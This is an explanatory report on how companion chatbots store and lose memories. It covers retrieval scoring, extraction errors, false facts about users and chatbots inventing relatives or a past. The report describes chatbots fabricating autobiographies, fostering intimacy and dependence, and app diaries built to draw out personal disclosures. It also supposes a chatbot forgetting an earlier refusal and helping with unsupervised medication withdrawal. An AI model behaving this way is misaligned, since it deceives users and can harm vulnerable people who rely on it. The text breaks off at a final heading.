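# Memory and inconsistency in companion chatbots, and their effect on safety in long conversations

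## What does a companion chatbot remember, and where is it kept?

A companion chatbot is one that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship. Some are dedicated apps, such as Replika, where the user designs a character and may talk to it for months. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that a person has come to use for company. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. It also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% of whom had used an AI companion at least once.

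People come back to a companion chatbot for its continuity. It keeps a persona, meaning a name, a history, a manner and a set of values, and it refers to things the user mentioned last week. When that continuity breaks, the chatbot may grant in week six a request it refused in week one, or mention a sister the user does not have. How serious the lapse is depends on what was lost or changed, which depends on where the record of the relationship is kept.

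### How a reply is assembled

The language model in a companion chatbot keeps no record of its conversations with a user. It is a large set of numbers that takes in text and produces more text, and those numbers do not change when it replies. A company may later train a new model on users' conversations, but that is a slow and general process, unlike looking up what one person said. For each reply, software around the model therefore assembles a new document containing everything the model is to take into account. This document must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read when it writes a reply. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word.

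The document usually opens with the system prompt, the operator's instructions, which contain the persona and the safety rules. A stored profile of the user comes next, with a name, an age and perhaps a job. The software then adds a few memories, which are short sentences about the user or the relationship. It fetches them from a database outside the model, which is the chatbot's long-term memory. Retrieval is the step that picks which entries to show for the current message. The document ends with a summary of older conversation, then the most recent turns word for word (a turn is one message and its reply), and finally the user's new message.

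Products differ in how they order the text they give the model. *Three Memory Architectures for AI Companions*, an undated essay by Emotion Machine, a company that builds a platform for companion developers, describes one order in detail. Its software starts with the core system prompt and any extra instructions the developer has attached to the situation, followed by memories, reference documents where relevant, the user's profile, temporary notes on the current session (one sitting), recent messages and the new message. The essay also borrows a comparison from *MemGPT*, a 2023 paper by Packer and colleagues. The context window is like a computer's working memory, which is small and immediately available, while the external store is like its disk, where a file has no effect until a program loads it.

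A fact in the database doesn't affect the reply unless it reaches the document. If it doesn't, the chatbot answers as though the user had never mentioned it, and just as fluently, because nothing in the text indicates that the fact is missing.

The chatbot receives its safety rules as text, like everything else, but the operator's software inserts them again before each reply, so they do not drop out as the conversation grows. Boundaries that the chatbot has stated in conversation are not reinserted this way. If it told a user in the first week that it would not be her only support, that statement can drop out like any other old message.

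### How a memory is made, changed and deleted

Emotion Machine has run two memory systems for ordinary chat, and between them they cover most of what can happen to a memory.

In its earlier system, a small language model rates the importance of each piece of the conversation from 1 to 10. Names and commitments score 9 or 10, and chit-chat scores 4 or less. Pattern-matching rules raise scores that are obviously too low. A message containing "my name is" gets at least 0.85 on a scale that runs to 1, and one containing "I can't" or "I never" gets at least 0.65. The system stores anything above 0.55 in the database with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.

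Retrieval does not run at every turn. It starts when the message contains a cue such as "remember" or "do you know", or else about every second turn or after a pause of thirty seconds. The software then finds some 300 entries whose embeddings lie near that of the query and ranks them by a product:

score = similarity × importance × user weight × 0.995^h

Here h is the number of hours since the system last used the entry. The fifteen highest-scoring entries go into the prompt, provided they clear a minimum score. The last factor halves an unused entry's score in a little under six days and leaves less than 3% of it after thirty. An entry recording that the user once reacted badly to stopping a medicine, with importance 0.9 and similarity 0.8 to the present message, scores about 0.02 after a month without use. An entry about the user's taste in music, last used yesterday, with importance 0.6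 and similarity 0.3, scores 0.16, eight times as much. The older entry may still make the top fifteen, but enough recent trivia will push it out.

The company's later system drops the ranking. It keeps one list of entries, each with a type (identity, preference, goal, event, relationship or other) and a date, and puts the entire list into every prompt. After each turn, a background process sends the list and the latest messages to a language model, which returns instructions to add, update or delete entries. A poor search can no longer cause the chatbot to miss a stored fact. But the list grows as the relationship continues, and a model now determines which sentence replaces which, out of the user's sight. Emotion Machine recommends this design for most companions, though it says it has no good way to merge related entries or to forget, and no quantitative measure of how well its memory works.

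Compaction runs alongside both systems, replacing older conversation with a shorter summary to save space. Emotion Machine does this at 200, 400 and 600 messages.

When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said that users could ask the chatbot to remember something, and that it would also "pick up details itself". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all memories were stored the second way. The study used the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request, which the researchers detected by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "forget". That search would miss requests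 in unusual wording, so the unrequested share is probably slightly below 96%, but any plausible correction would still leave the large majority of entries unrequested.

Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the memory entries and classed 52% as containing psychological information, such as a wish or a fear. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from storing such details unless users asked it to. The labels for personal data are rough, since the model agreed with human annotators 73% of the time. The researchers judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written, so the rest may contain errors that later replies repeat.

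Deleting a fact is hard because it can be stored in several places. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove one to delete the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, and to clear it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. If they delete only the chat, a separate saved memory can remain. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

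### Six weeks in a 32,000-token window

A hypothetical example shows how these parts share limited space. Dana talks to a companion chatbot every evening for thirty turns of 200 tokens each. The operator divides the model's 32,000-token window as follows.

| Part of the document | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt (persona 1,200, safety rules 800) | 2,000 |
| User profile | 500 |
| Fifteen retrieved memories of about 40 tokens | 600 |
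| Summary of older conversation | 900 |
| Room for the reply | 1,000 |
| Recent turns and the new message | 27,000 |
| Total | 32,000 |

The 27,000 tokens hold 135 turns, or four and a half evenings, so the opening of the first conversation drops out during the fifth evening. By the end of the sixth week, Dana and the chatbot have exchanged 1,260 turns, about 252,000 tokens, and the window contains the verbatim text only from the middle of evening 38 onward.

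On evening 2, Dana mentioned her brother Luis, a nurse in Leeds. On evening 3, she described a frightening week in the spring, after she had stopped taking her antidepressants without telling her doctor. On evening 6, she asked the chatbot to help her stop taking them again, and it said it would not help unless her doctor was involved.

None of those words remain in the window on evening 42, but the three items are not equally available to the model. Luis has a line in the profile, which is included in every prompt. The spring episode is stored as one sentence in the database, and that sentence enters the prompt only if retrieval ranks it high enough. Suppose Dana writes that she is tired of feeling flat and wants to "start clean" before her holiday. Her message doesn't mention medicine, so a similarity search may well return her holiday plans and running schedule instead of the spring episode.

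The refusal is the most likely to be lost. Extraction mainly captures facts about the user, and in a list like Emotion Machine's, a statement by the chatbot about its own future conduct would fit only under "other". If the refusal isn't stored as an entry, it lasts only as long as the summary mentions it, and the summary compresses 225,000 tokens of lost conversation into 900. A general rule about medication in the system prompt would remain, so the chatbot might refuse again, but it would have no record that it had refused before, or why.

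A window ten times as large would hold all six weeks, and many current models have one. But the operator then pays to process the whole history for every reply, and Emotion Machine warns that models recall the window's contents less well as it fills.

### How the products differ

Companion apps publish little about their memory systems, and the best comparison so far examines the apps as a user sees them. From a list of more than 130 apps, Rauh and colleagues chose the five with the most users that focus on simulated relationships, which were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they recorded a scripted walk-through of each app during account setup, then as a free user, then as a subscriber. They also reopened the apps after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. Two researchers independently annotated the free and subscriber stages for manipulative design and for features that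 present the character as human.

The researchers encountered memory mostly as a selling point. They recorded misleading claims about the characters' abilities in Linky, Nomi and Replika, including a claim of "infinite" memory. Paradot notified the user that it was creating memories, then asked the user to upgrade when they tapped to see them. Replika shows a "diary" in which the character records what it did and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues observed that some entries seemed designed to get the user to disclose more personal information. The diary also matters for consistency because it adds invented events in the character's life to the user's picture of the relationship.

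Nomi builds memory into a fairly plain one-to-one companion. HiWaifu and Linky focus on large catalogues of characters, and one HiWaifu reviewer on Google Play complained that it had "lost track of the conversation". The researchers acknowledge that their walk-throughs were too short to test whether any of the five apps recalls facts correctly after weeks of use. Their results therefore describe what the apps' makers promise about memory and charge for it, not how well it works.

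ChatGPT's memory is much better documented, and it has changed several times. OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024 and, by its later account, first released them that April. They were short notes in a list that the user could inspect. The company now says that early version depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip in July. This is hard to reconcile with the donated histories, in which 96% of entries were saved without the user asking.

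The larger change came on April 10, 2025, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now refer to all of a user's past conversations as well as to the saved list. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first, though Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* noted that the initial release left out the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Free users received a lighter version, covering recent conversations, from June 3, 2025. ChatGPT can now "behave as if it has recall", as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) put it, because a background process derives notes from past chats and the software adds the relevant ones to new conversations. It does not reread every old transcript before it answers. OpenAI warns that these notes can change over time and omit details, whereas saved memories stay until the user deletes them. Futurism has since reported accounts from users and families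 who link mental health crises to the update.

ChatGPT's present memory system dates from June 2026. OpenAI calls the background process "dreaming", and its *Dreaming* presents the new version as a remedy for stale or incorrect memories. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now writes a prose profile of the user under headings such as work and hobbies and revises it without prompting. Users can correct an entry or mark it "Don't mention this again". Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that they can also look up which stored information shaped a particular answer.

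The Decoder reports that successful recall of facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system, while the score for keeping memories up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own product. By these figures, about one in six attempts to recall a fact still fails, as do a quarter of the tests of whether memories are up to date.

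The controls also have gaps. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide that its publisher checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, says the visible summary may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on. It also says a "temporary" chat, which creates no memories, can still use existing ones unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat at the start. In 2024, OpenAI told users that temporary chats would not use memory.

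Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also keep information between conversations. In April 2026, the note-taking company Glasp described Claude's memory as readable files that the user could edit, and Gemini's as an automatic profile that the user could not see. Glasp promotes its own product as an alternative to both, and these features change within months, so its comparison is only a rough guide to how they work now.

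All these services normally keep the record on the operator's computers, so what happens to it depends on what happens to the operator. Character.AI, a platform where users create characters and chat with them, is an example. Its parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* confirmed the filing and reported that the service was still running.

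On December 2, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer for its platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) said that the accounts, characters and chat histories of users aged 18 and over would pass to the new owner. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that state attorneys general had opposed the sale of user data. The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on December 7. A person who has confided in a character for two years may have their whole chat history transferred to a company they have never dealt with.

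### Three different failures

Suppose that on evening 42 Dana directly asks for help to come off her tablets, and the chatbot helps her. One explanation is that the spring episode and the earlier refusal never reached the document, so the model couldn't use either. In other cases where information is lost, the model confidently invents something to fill the gap, which researchers call confabulation.

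The chatbot's behaviour may also have shifted gradually over hundreds of affectionate turns, even if both items are still in the context window word for word. This change is known as persona drift.

The chatbot may also have misused accurate memories. It may have retrieved true and harmless entries, such as that Dana is careful and reads a lot about health, and these may have made a dangerous request look reasonable. More storage and better search would help with lost information, but they would not by themselves stop the persona from drifting, and they could give the model more true details to justify a bad answer.

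## How does a chatbot come to state false facts about a user's life and family?

A companion chatbot that asks after a husband the user has left may be repeating a false entry from its long-term memory or inventing a detail to fill a gap. In the first case, the error is already in the text that the software assembled for the model, and a careful person reading that text would make the same mistake. In the second, the model introduces the error as it writes. The chatbot sounds equally confident in both cases.

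### How a true remark becomes a false record

When software condenses a message about someone else into a memory entry, the entry can leave out who the message was about. The Wall Street Journal gave an example in May 2026, in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*. A parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms, and weeks later the chatbot bases its productivity advice on attention difficulties that it attributes to the parent. A chatbot can also attribute the user's details to someone else. One participant interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions and memory, described a chatbot that put the participant's own academic details into material about another person.

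Sharing an account can also lead a chatbot to state false facts about a user. Suppose one partner polishes a résumé, the other later asks an unrelated question, and the reply includes tips for a job search. The software may have recorded and retrieved everything correctly, but it treated two people as one. Comparing the memory entry with the original message would not reveal this error.

Other entries are true when the software stores them but become false later. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told his chatbots that he had a spouse and three children. After he and his wife separated, he had to tell a chatbot so that it would not include her in a future trip. It then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about work. It also kept applying his weight-loss plan to restaurant recommendations while he was travelling. Mike Taylor,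 a consultant in New Jersey, once mentioned that he was a British expat. A chatbot later recommended a "proper pint" to him, although he had moved for the American bars.

Of these reported cases, only the wife in the travel plans would have been a false fact. The divorce, the diet and the nationality were true, but the chatbots applied them where they weren't relevant. Participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) also described chatbots misapplying true facts, which the study calls over-anchoring.

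Del Rosario told the chatbot about the separation, but people often mention an event without stating its consequences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested how models cope with this, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some of the users went through a life event that changed a preference, and they mentioned the event but not the new preference. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of the five-option questions correctly, though scores were low partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy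 by 11 to 22 points. Those models had the evidence but did not infer the change from it. Similarly, if a user writes that she has "moved into her own place", a chatbot may still assume that she and her husband are together.

Short qualifiers such as "suspected", "ruled out" and "when I was fifteen" are also easy to lose, and they reverse or limit the meaning of the words around them. *ColaBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, includes a user who confirms taking a prescription pain medicine. The memory derived from this classes the medicine as an opioid, which the user never did, and the answer then applies opioid guidance to that user. Such errors are more likely when memories go through many processing steps. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes a companion toy for children in which a small model extracts memories from chunks of a finished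 session, merges the results, then compares each new memory with similar old ones and may overwrite the old ones. The developers also tried a step to clarify dates and times, but removed it because the model did it poorly.

Role-play can also lead a chatbot to state false facts about a user, because the user writes lines that describe a character. If Dana, the hypothetical user from the previous section, plays a widow in a story, a process that reads "since my husband died" without the start of the scene can mistake it for a disclosure about her own life. Fiction is a large part of chatbot use. Li and colleagues made 26% of their test conversations collaborative storytelling, based on data about real use.

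A chatbot's memory system can also record the chatbot's own words as facts about the user. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the assistant congratulates a user on the support of her friends Linda and Mark. She thanks it and refers to Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that persistent memory can also turn an assistant's proposal that the user ignored into an apparent instruction from the user.

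Finally, the record may be correct but missing from the prompt. If Dana asks what her brother Luis, a nurse, was worried about last month and retrieval returns nothing useful, the model can admit that it doesn't know or guess something a nurse would be likely to worry about. Such a guess is confabulation, which can happen even when the stored record has no false entries. Chatbots also invent facts about themselves, but for other reasons.

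### One biopsy, four stages

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of memory into four stages: writing, updating, retrieving and answering. It calls a stage faulty if the needed fact was correct in the stage's input but is wrong or missing in its output. With this definition, one can follow a single remark through the stages.

Suppose that on evening 10 Dana writes, "my sister's biopsy came back clear". She has spent the previous three evenings talking about the lump and her fear of cancer.

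| Stage | What happens | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, evening 10 | The extraction model condenses four evenings of worry into "Dana's sister has cancer" | Dana's message is still in the context window and contains the word "clear" |
| Updating, evening 11 | Dana writes that her sister is out celebrating. The model that maintains the list finds no medical news and leaves the entry alone | The new message fits badly with the entry, and an older entry, "sister awaiting biopsy result", has no bad result to follow it |
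| Retrieving, evening 38 | Dana mentions that her sister is coming to stay. The search returns the cancer entry because it concerns the sister | A link from the entry to the original message, if the software kept one |
| Answering, evening 38 | The chatbot writes that it is so sorry about her sister's cancer and hopes they can make the most of their time together | Very little, since the entry supports the sentence, though the model could still ask how the sister is |

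The best time to catch the mistake is at the start, when the source and the summary can be compared directly. Dana's message leaves the window during evening 15. After that, the only way to find the error is to check the entry against a saved copy of the conversation, and a chatbot that answers from its memory entries doesn't do that.

Other errors could have produced the same condolence. The software might have stored "cancer scare, biopsy clear" correctly and then lost "biopsy clear" in compaction. It might have kept the correct entry but retrieved only the older one about a lump. Or the document might have contained both entries, and the model might have misread them.

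### Why a stored error comes back

A mistake the model makes in a reply stays among the recent turns and, if nobody repeats it and extraction doesn't save it, drops out of Dana's window after four and a half evenings. A false entry in the memory list is stored outside the window and returns whenever the software selects it. The later Emotion Machine design puts the whole list into every prompt, so the false entry is present for every reply.

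Ranking can make this worse. Under the company's earlier formula, an entry's score decays only while the entry goes unused, so one misplaced condolence makes another more likely. The software may also extract a second entry from the condolence, such as "Dana is supporting her sister through cancer", which leaves two records supporting the false fact.

Jiang and colleagues tested how often an error planted in memory persists and leads to wrong answers. They took questions that a memory system had answered correctly, changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value in 133 cases, and let the rest of the conversation run. For comparison, they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts. The wrong value was still in memory at the end of the conversation 80% of the time. The system then gave a wrong answer in 45% of cases, and it quoted the altered record as evidence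 in 97% of those answers. When the sentences were only reordered, it gave a wrong answer in 2% of cases.

More than half of the planted errors did no visible harm, largely because the correct fact was often available elsewhere. A planted error raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supported the right answer, and by 10 points when one did. Family news is less likely to have that support, because people often repeat their own job or city, but Dana may mention her sister's result only once.

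### Where memory systems go wrong

Most tests of memory score only the final answer, but HaluMem scores each stage separately. Chen and colleagues generated long conversations for 20 simulated users, with 14,948 annotated facts and 3,467 questions. After each session, they checked several memory systems, which are software that developers attach to a language model. The table gives results for the shorter of the test's two versions. It omits a variant of Mem0 with nearly identical scores, and it has no extraction score for Zep, which did not offer the access needed to measure it.

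| System | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Zep | not scored | 47% | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Updating is the weakest stage. The systems almost never wrote a wrong update (about 1% at most), but they missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made. Much of this follows from failures in extraction, since a system cannot revise a fact it never stored. If it did store the fact, a missed update leaves the old version in place, so the record still lists the former husband as the user's husband.

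Storing more does not solve the problem. In the longer version of the test, which added irrelevant dialogue up to a million tokens per user, MemOS captured 82% of the true facts but ignored only 29% of the false claims that the assistant had mentioned and the user had never confirmed, down from 45% in the shorter version. Mem0 ignored 88% of such claims, mainly because it stored so little, capturing only 3% of the true facts. Some systems also captured fewer of the facts about relationships than of those about personal traits. In the shorter version, Supermemory captured 21% of relationship facts and 32% of personal ones, although MemOS showed no such gap.

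The conversations are synthetic, and GPT-4o did the scoring. Several of the researchers also worked on MemOS, which ranked first on most measures, so the pattern of errors is more reliable than the ranking.

Later studies place the main weakness at different stages. Jiang and colleagues' own system, built on a small model, failed 467 of 1,711 questions about conversations with text and images. They traced 394 of these failures to a stage by replacing one stage's output at a time with a correct version. Retrieval accounted for 34% of the 394, writing for 18% and updating for 10%, which leaves 38% for answering. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, had people annotate 160 failures from four systems and found that each system failed in a different pattern. Mem0 tended to keep the gist of what a user said and drop the details, and its updates sometimes changed a memory's date but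 not its content, so an old fact could look recent. EverMemOS made few extraction errors but often failed at retrieval. Developers therefore can't assume that two products have the same weak stage.

In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) inspected each prompt before the model responded. Their memory store gave each changeable fact a label, such as a person plus "meeting time", and replaced the old value when a new one came in under the same label. None of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when the labels were correct, but 70.3% did without correct labels, usually alongside the current value. The researchers deliberately revised 80% of the facts in the test, so outdated values would be less common in ordinary conversation.

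Assigning correct labels was the hard part. When the researchers made the software miss 20% of revisions, outdated values appeared in 37% of prompts. When it instead assigned 20% of revisions to the wrong label, the current value was lost for 22.5% of queries. If a user has two sisters, such mislabelling could overwrite one sister's diagnosis with the other's. In a public set of more natural conversations, the models had to work out for themselves which statements revised earlier ones, and they recognised at most 6.2% of the revisions.

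Shared first names caused retrieval errors even when the labels were right. Of 223 queries with an ambiguous name, 145 brought a fact about the wrong person into the prompt. In 94 of those 145, the right fact ranked first and the wrong one ranked lower. A test of only the final answer would count such a case as a success whenever the model happened to use the right fact.

### A false family story with no stored memory

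In March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a father of three who has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the story included his real home town, Trondheim, and the real number and sex of his children. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the ages were also correct, while the complaint claims only that the age gap was very close to the real one.

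According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory function was off, so a damaged memory entry would not explain this mixture of true and false details. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes how little else is certain. Noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name. He had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, but noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. Noyb said, without showing evidence, that the answer could be reproduced in other accounts, but The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The true details may have come from the model's training text or from Holmen's earlier messages. The model could also have guessed Trondheim by chance, since it is one of Norway's largest cities.

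A user cannot delete a false claim that has no stored entry. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine for breaching the accuracy rule in European data protection law. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that in an earlier case, over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told the group it could block data on certain prompts but not correct it. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. noyb accepts that the false story no longer appears, but argues that the data may remain inside the model. noyb's case page lists the case as pending, and its latest entry, from June 2025, names the Irish regulator as the lead authority.

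### What the reply can tell us about the source

A false reply reveals little about where the error arose. True details in the same reply do not prove that the chatbot used a stored memory, as Holmen's case shows. A false claim that recurs in similar form across separate sessions is better evidence of a stored memory, but a model can also make the same guess twice. A matching entry in the user's visible memory list is stronger evidence still. A missing entry is less conclusive, since the list may not include everything the chatbot can draw on.

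Researchers who assign causes to these errors use records of what the system did. *VoxMem* (2026), a test of memory in voice assistants, distinguishes real content attached to the wrong speaker from answers that no conversation supports, and it never classifies an error from the response alone. Even with full records, the cause is often unclear. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the complete logs of failed cases and the correct answers, and with the best of three methods it identified the faulty operation 46% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues asked a model to diagnose its own memory, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases with a planted false value. When they told it that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record it had quoted appeared to support the answer.

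Users have much less information to judge by, and some will doubt themselves first. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) asked people to explain why a family healthcare robot contradicted their own memory. When the robot revealed little about how it worked, 50% of participants attributed the discrepancy to themselves and about 20% to the robot. Dana knows that her sister is well, but she may be less sure when she last changed a dose.

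## Why do chatbots claim a family, a past or powers they do not have?

A chatbot can also state false facts about itself. It may mention a sister, describe a childhood, or say that it has reported a conversation to its maker. The user may have asked for a character with a sister, or the operator may have written her into the system prompt. In other cases the model invents her unprompted, which is self-confabulation. The chatbot's words may be the same in each case, but the remedy depends on who introduced the sister and whether the user knows she is fictional.

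### Who wrote the backstory?

If Dana asks her chatbot to play a lighthouse keeper with three brothers, she knows the brothers are fiction. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up rules for how chatbots should behave towards people and tested 26 models against them. Their rule against invented personal details exempts any backstory the user explicitly requested.

When an operator writes the persona, the user may never see the instructions behind it. Meta's character "Big sis Billie" greeted people on Facebook Messenger as "your older sister and confidante". Most people would recognise that greeting as a role, but they could not tell from it which later statements were also part of the role.

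A model often invents details that its written persona doesn't cover. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. One of them felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she later found, and said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She thought it had made up the story to fit its persona. A thousand-word persona can give a character a job and colleagues, but it can't list every meal, so the model makes up the rest as the user asks for it.

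### Why a model invents a past

People often respond to a personal disclosure with a similar one. Someone who hears that a friend's dog has died will often talk about a dog of their own. Language models learn from text full of such exchanges, so when a user describes a loss, a likely reply is a claim of a similar loss. Later training may strengthen the habit. Huang and colleagues argue that models trained on people's preferences can learn to manufacture intimacy, because users respond well to affection and to claims of special understanding. They also cite long-standing psychological research that links self-disclosure to liking.

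Once the model has made a claim, it is more likely to repeat it because the claim is now in the conversation history. Suppose that on evening 12 Dana writes that her brother Luis is moving to Canada, and the chatbot replies that its own brother moved abroad and found the first year hard. The next evening she asks for the name of the chatbot's brother. The history now includes the chatbot's statement about a brother, and the continuation that fits best is a name. To tell the truth, the model would have to contradict its earlier statement.

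If the software doesn't save the detail about the brother and Dana asks about him on evening 30, the chatbot may say that it has no brother or give him a different name. An invented past can therefore cause contradictions later, even if the chatbot repeats it consistently for a while.

Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-breaking recurs. They took 90 opening messages and the replies of three older models, then used a simulated user to continue each conversation for three more exchanges. If the first reply broke a rule, the model broke the same rule again in 82% of cases. If the first reply was clean, a breach followed in 46%. These figures pool all nine of the rules they tested, including those on flattery and casual speech. The first breach may not have caused the later ones, since some topics may repeatedly prompt the same behaviour.

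### An experiment on self-confabulation

Chen measured self-confabulation directly in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (July 2026). The first attempt found almost none. In those conversations the user relied on the model more and more, which encouraged it to promise support but gave it little occasion to talk about itself.

Chen then used material in which a user shares a concrete experience and asks the model to respond in kind. The model now invented a past on about 40% of turns, describing pets, a recent breakup, and a working-class childhood with a specific mother. The paper's examples include a claim to have volunteered on a youth crisis line, which a user in distress could take as a qualification.

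Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Condition | Share of turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| User leans on the model for support | about 0% |
| User shares an experience and invites one back | 39% in the model's reasoning, 36% in its replies |
| Same kind of material, plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Same kind of material, instruction not to claim a past | 1% |

The reasoning in the table is the text that the model writes before it replies. The rates for the reasoning and the reply were close, so the model wasn't inventing a past in its reasoning and then leaving it out of the reply. The inventions also occurred with the plain prompt, so they don't depend on a companion persona, though the lower rate suggests that the companion prompt contributes. An unrelated rule of the same kind did not reduce the inventions, so the content of the instruction mattered.

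A fall from 39% to 1% is a large effect for one sentence, and an operator could easily add that sentence to a system prompt. But the paper identifies the model only as "a reasoning model", so we cannot attribute these figures to a particular product or assume that other models behave the same way. The experiment also does not show whether the instruction would work in a conversation that already contains weeks of invented family history. It might not, because Chen found in the same paper that a model's stance towards the user could outlast the prompt that had established it.

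Chen also tested whether invented pasts make a model's replies foster more dependence, but the result was inconclusive. Across 19 pairs of dialogues, the Bayes factor was about 1.1, meaning the data fit an effect and no effect about equally well. Chen argues that self-confabulation is a failure either way, because a model has no autobiography and any human past it claims must be false.

### Measuring claims of relatives and daily life

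Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, studied how people react to such claims. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write both sides of 2,240 short conversations, and in most of them they told it to make the chatbot show one particular behaviour. Three of the behaviours concern an invented life:

- In a personal relationship claim, the chatbot says it has a relative, friend or partner other than the user. An example begins "My sister and I were talking the other day".
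- In a personal history claim, it describes its past experiences, feelings or beliefs.
- In a physical claim, it describes itself as acting in the physical world or having been somewhere.

The researchers requested these behaviours, so their data can't show how often chatbots produce them unprompted, but the data do show how readers judge them. In the first study, 628 American adults rated the conversations, and in the second, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria did. In the American study, a claimed relative or friend made readers less willing to confide in the chatbot or rely on it for information. In the larger study, such claims also made the chatbot seem less likable and less humanlike.

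These readers were judging a stranger's conversation of four to eight messages, and people in a relationship with a companion can react very differently. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, told his companion that his family didn't understand him, and it replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism. "We can relate to each other because of that," he told the researchers, and he considered the $40 he paid worthwhile. His account can't establish how common this reaction is, but it shows how a matching backstory can strengthen a bond that a passing reader would find off-putting.

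Huang and colleagues measured what models do when they are not told to invent anything. They started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and selected or rewrote 969 opening messages likely to provoke a breach of at least one rule. The rule on fabricated personal information covers claims to have relationships, a body, a home, daily routines, lived experiences or hobbies. Typical signs of a breach are phrases such as "when I was younger" and "my weekend".

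The best and worst of the 26 models differed by more than 50 percentage points in how often they broke this rule, which suggests that developers can train the habit out. Claude Opus 5.5 broke it least often. Claude Opus 4.6 broke it in 4.9% of the relevant checks, and in 5.9% when it had a large budget for reasoning first, so more reasoning did not help. The scoring is fairly trustworthy here, because the model judge agreed with human annotators in 39 of 40 comparisons.

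These rates don't describe everyday use, however. The researchers kept a check only if an earlier model had already failed it, which makes the test harder than ordinary conversation. They sent each message without a system prompt, which leaves out the persona a companion app would add. They also rephrased a few messages without changing the meaning, and the verdict on fabricated details flipped in 9 of 36 comparisons. Given this and Chen's near-zero and 40% results, a single figure for how often chatbots invent a past would mostly reflect the messages a researcher chose.

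### "I'm REAL"

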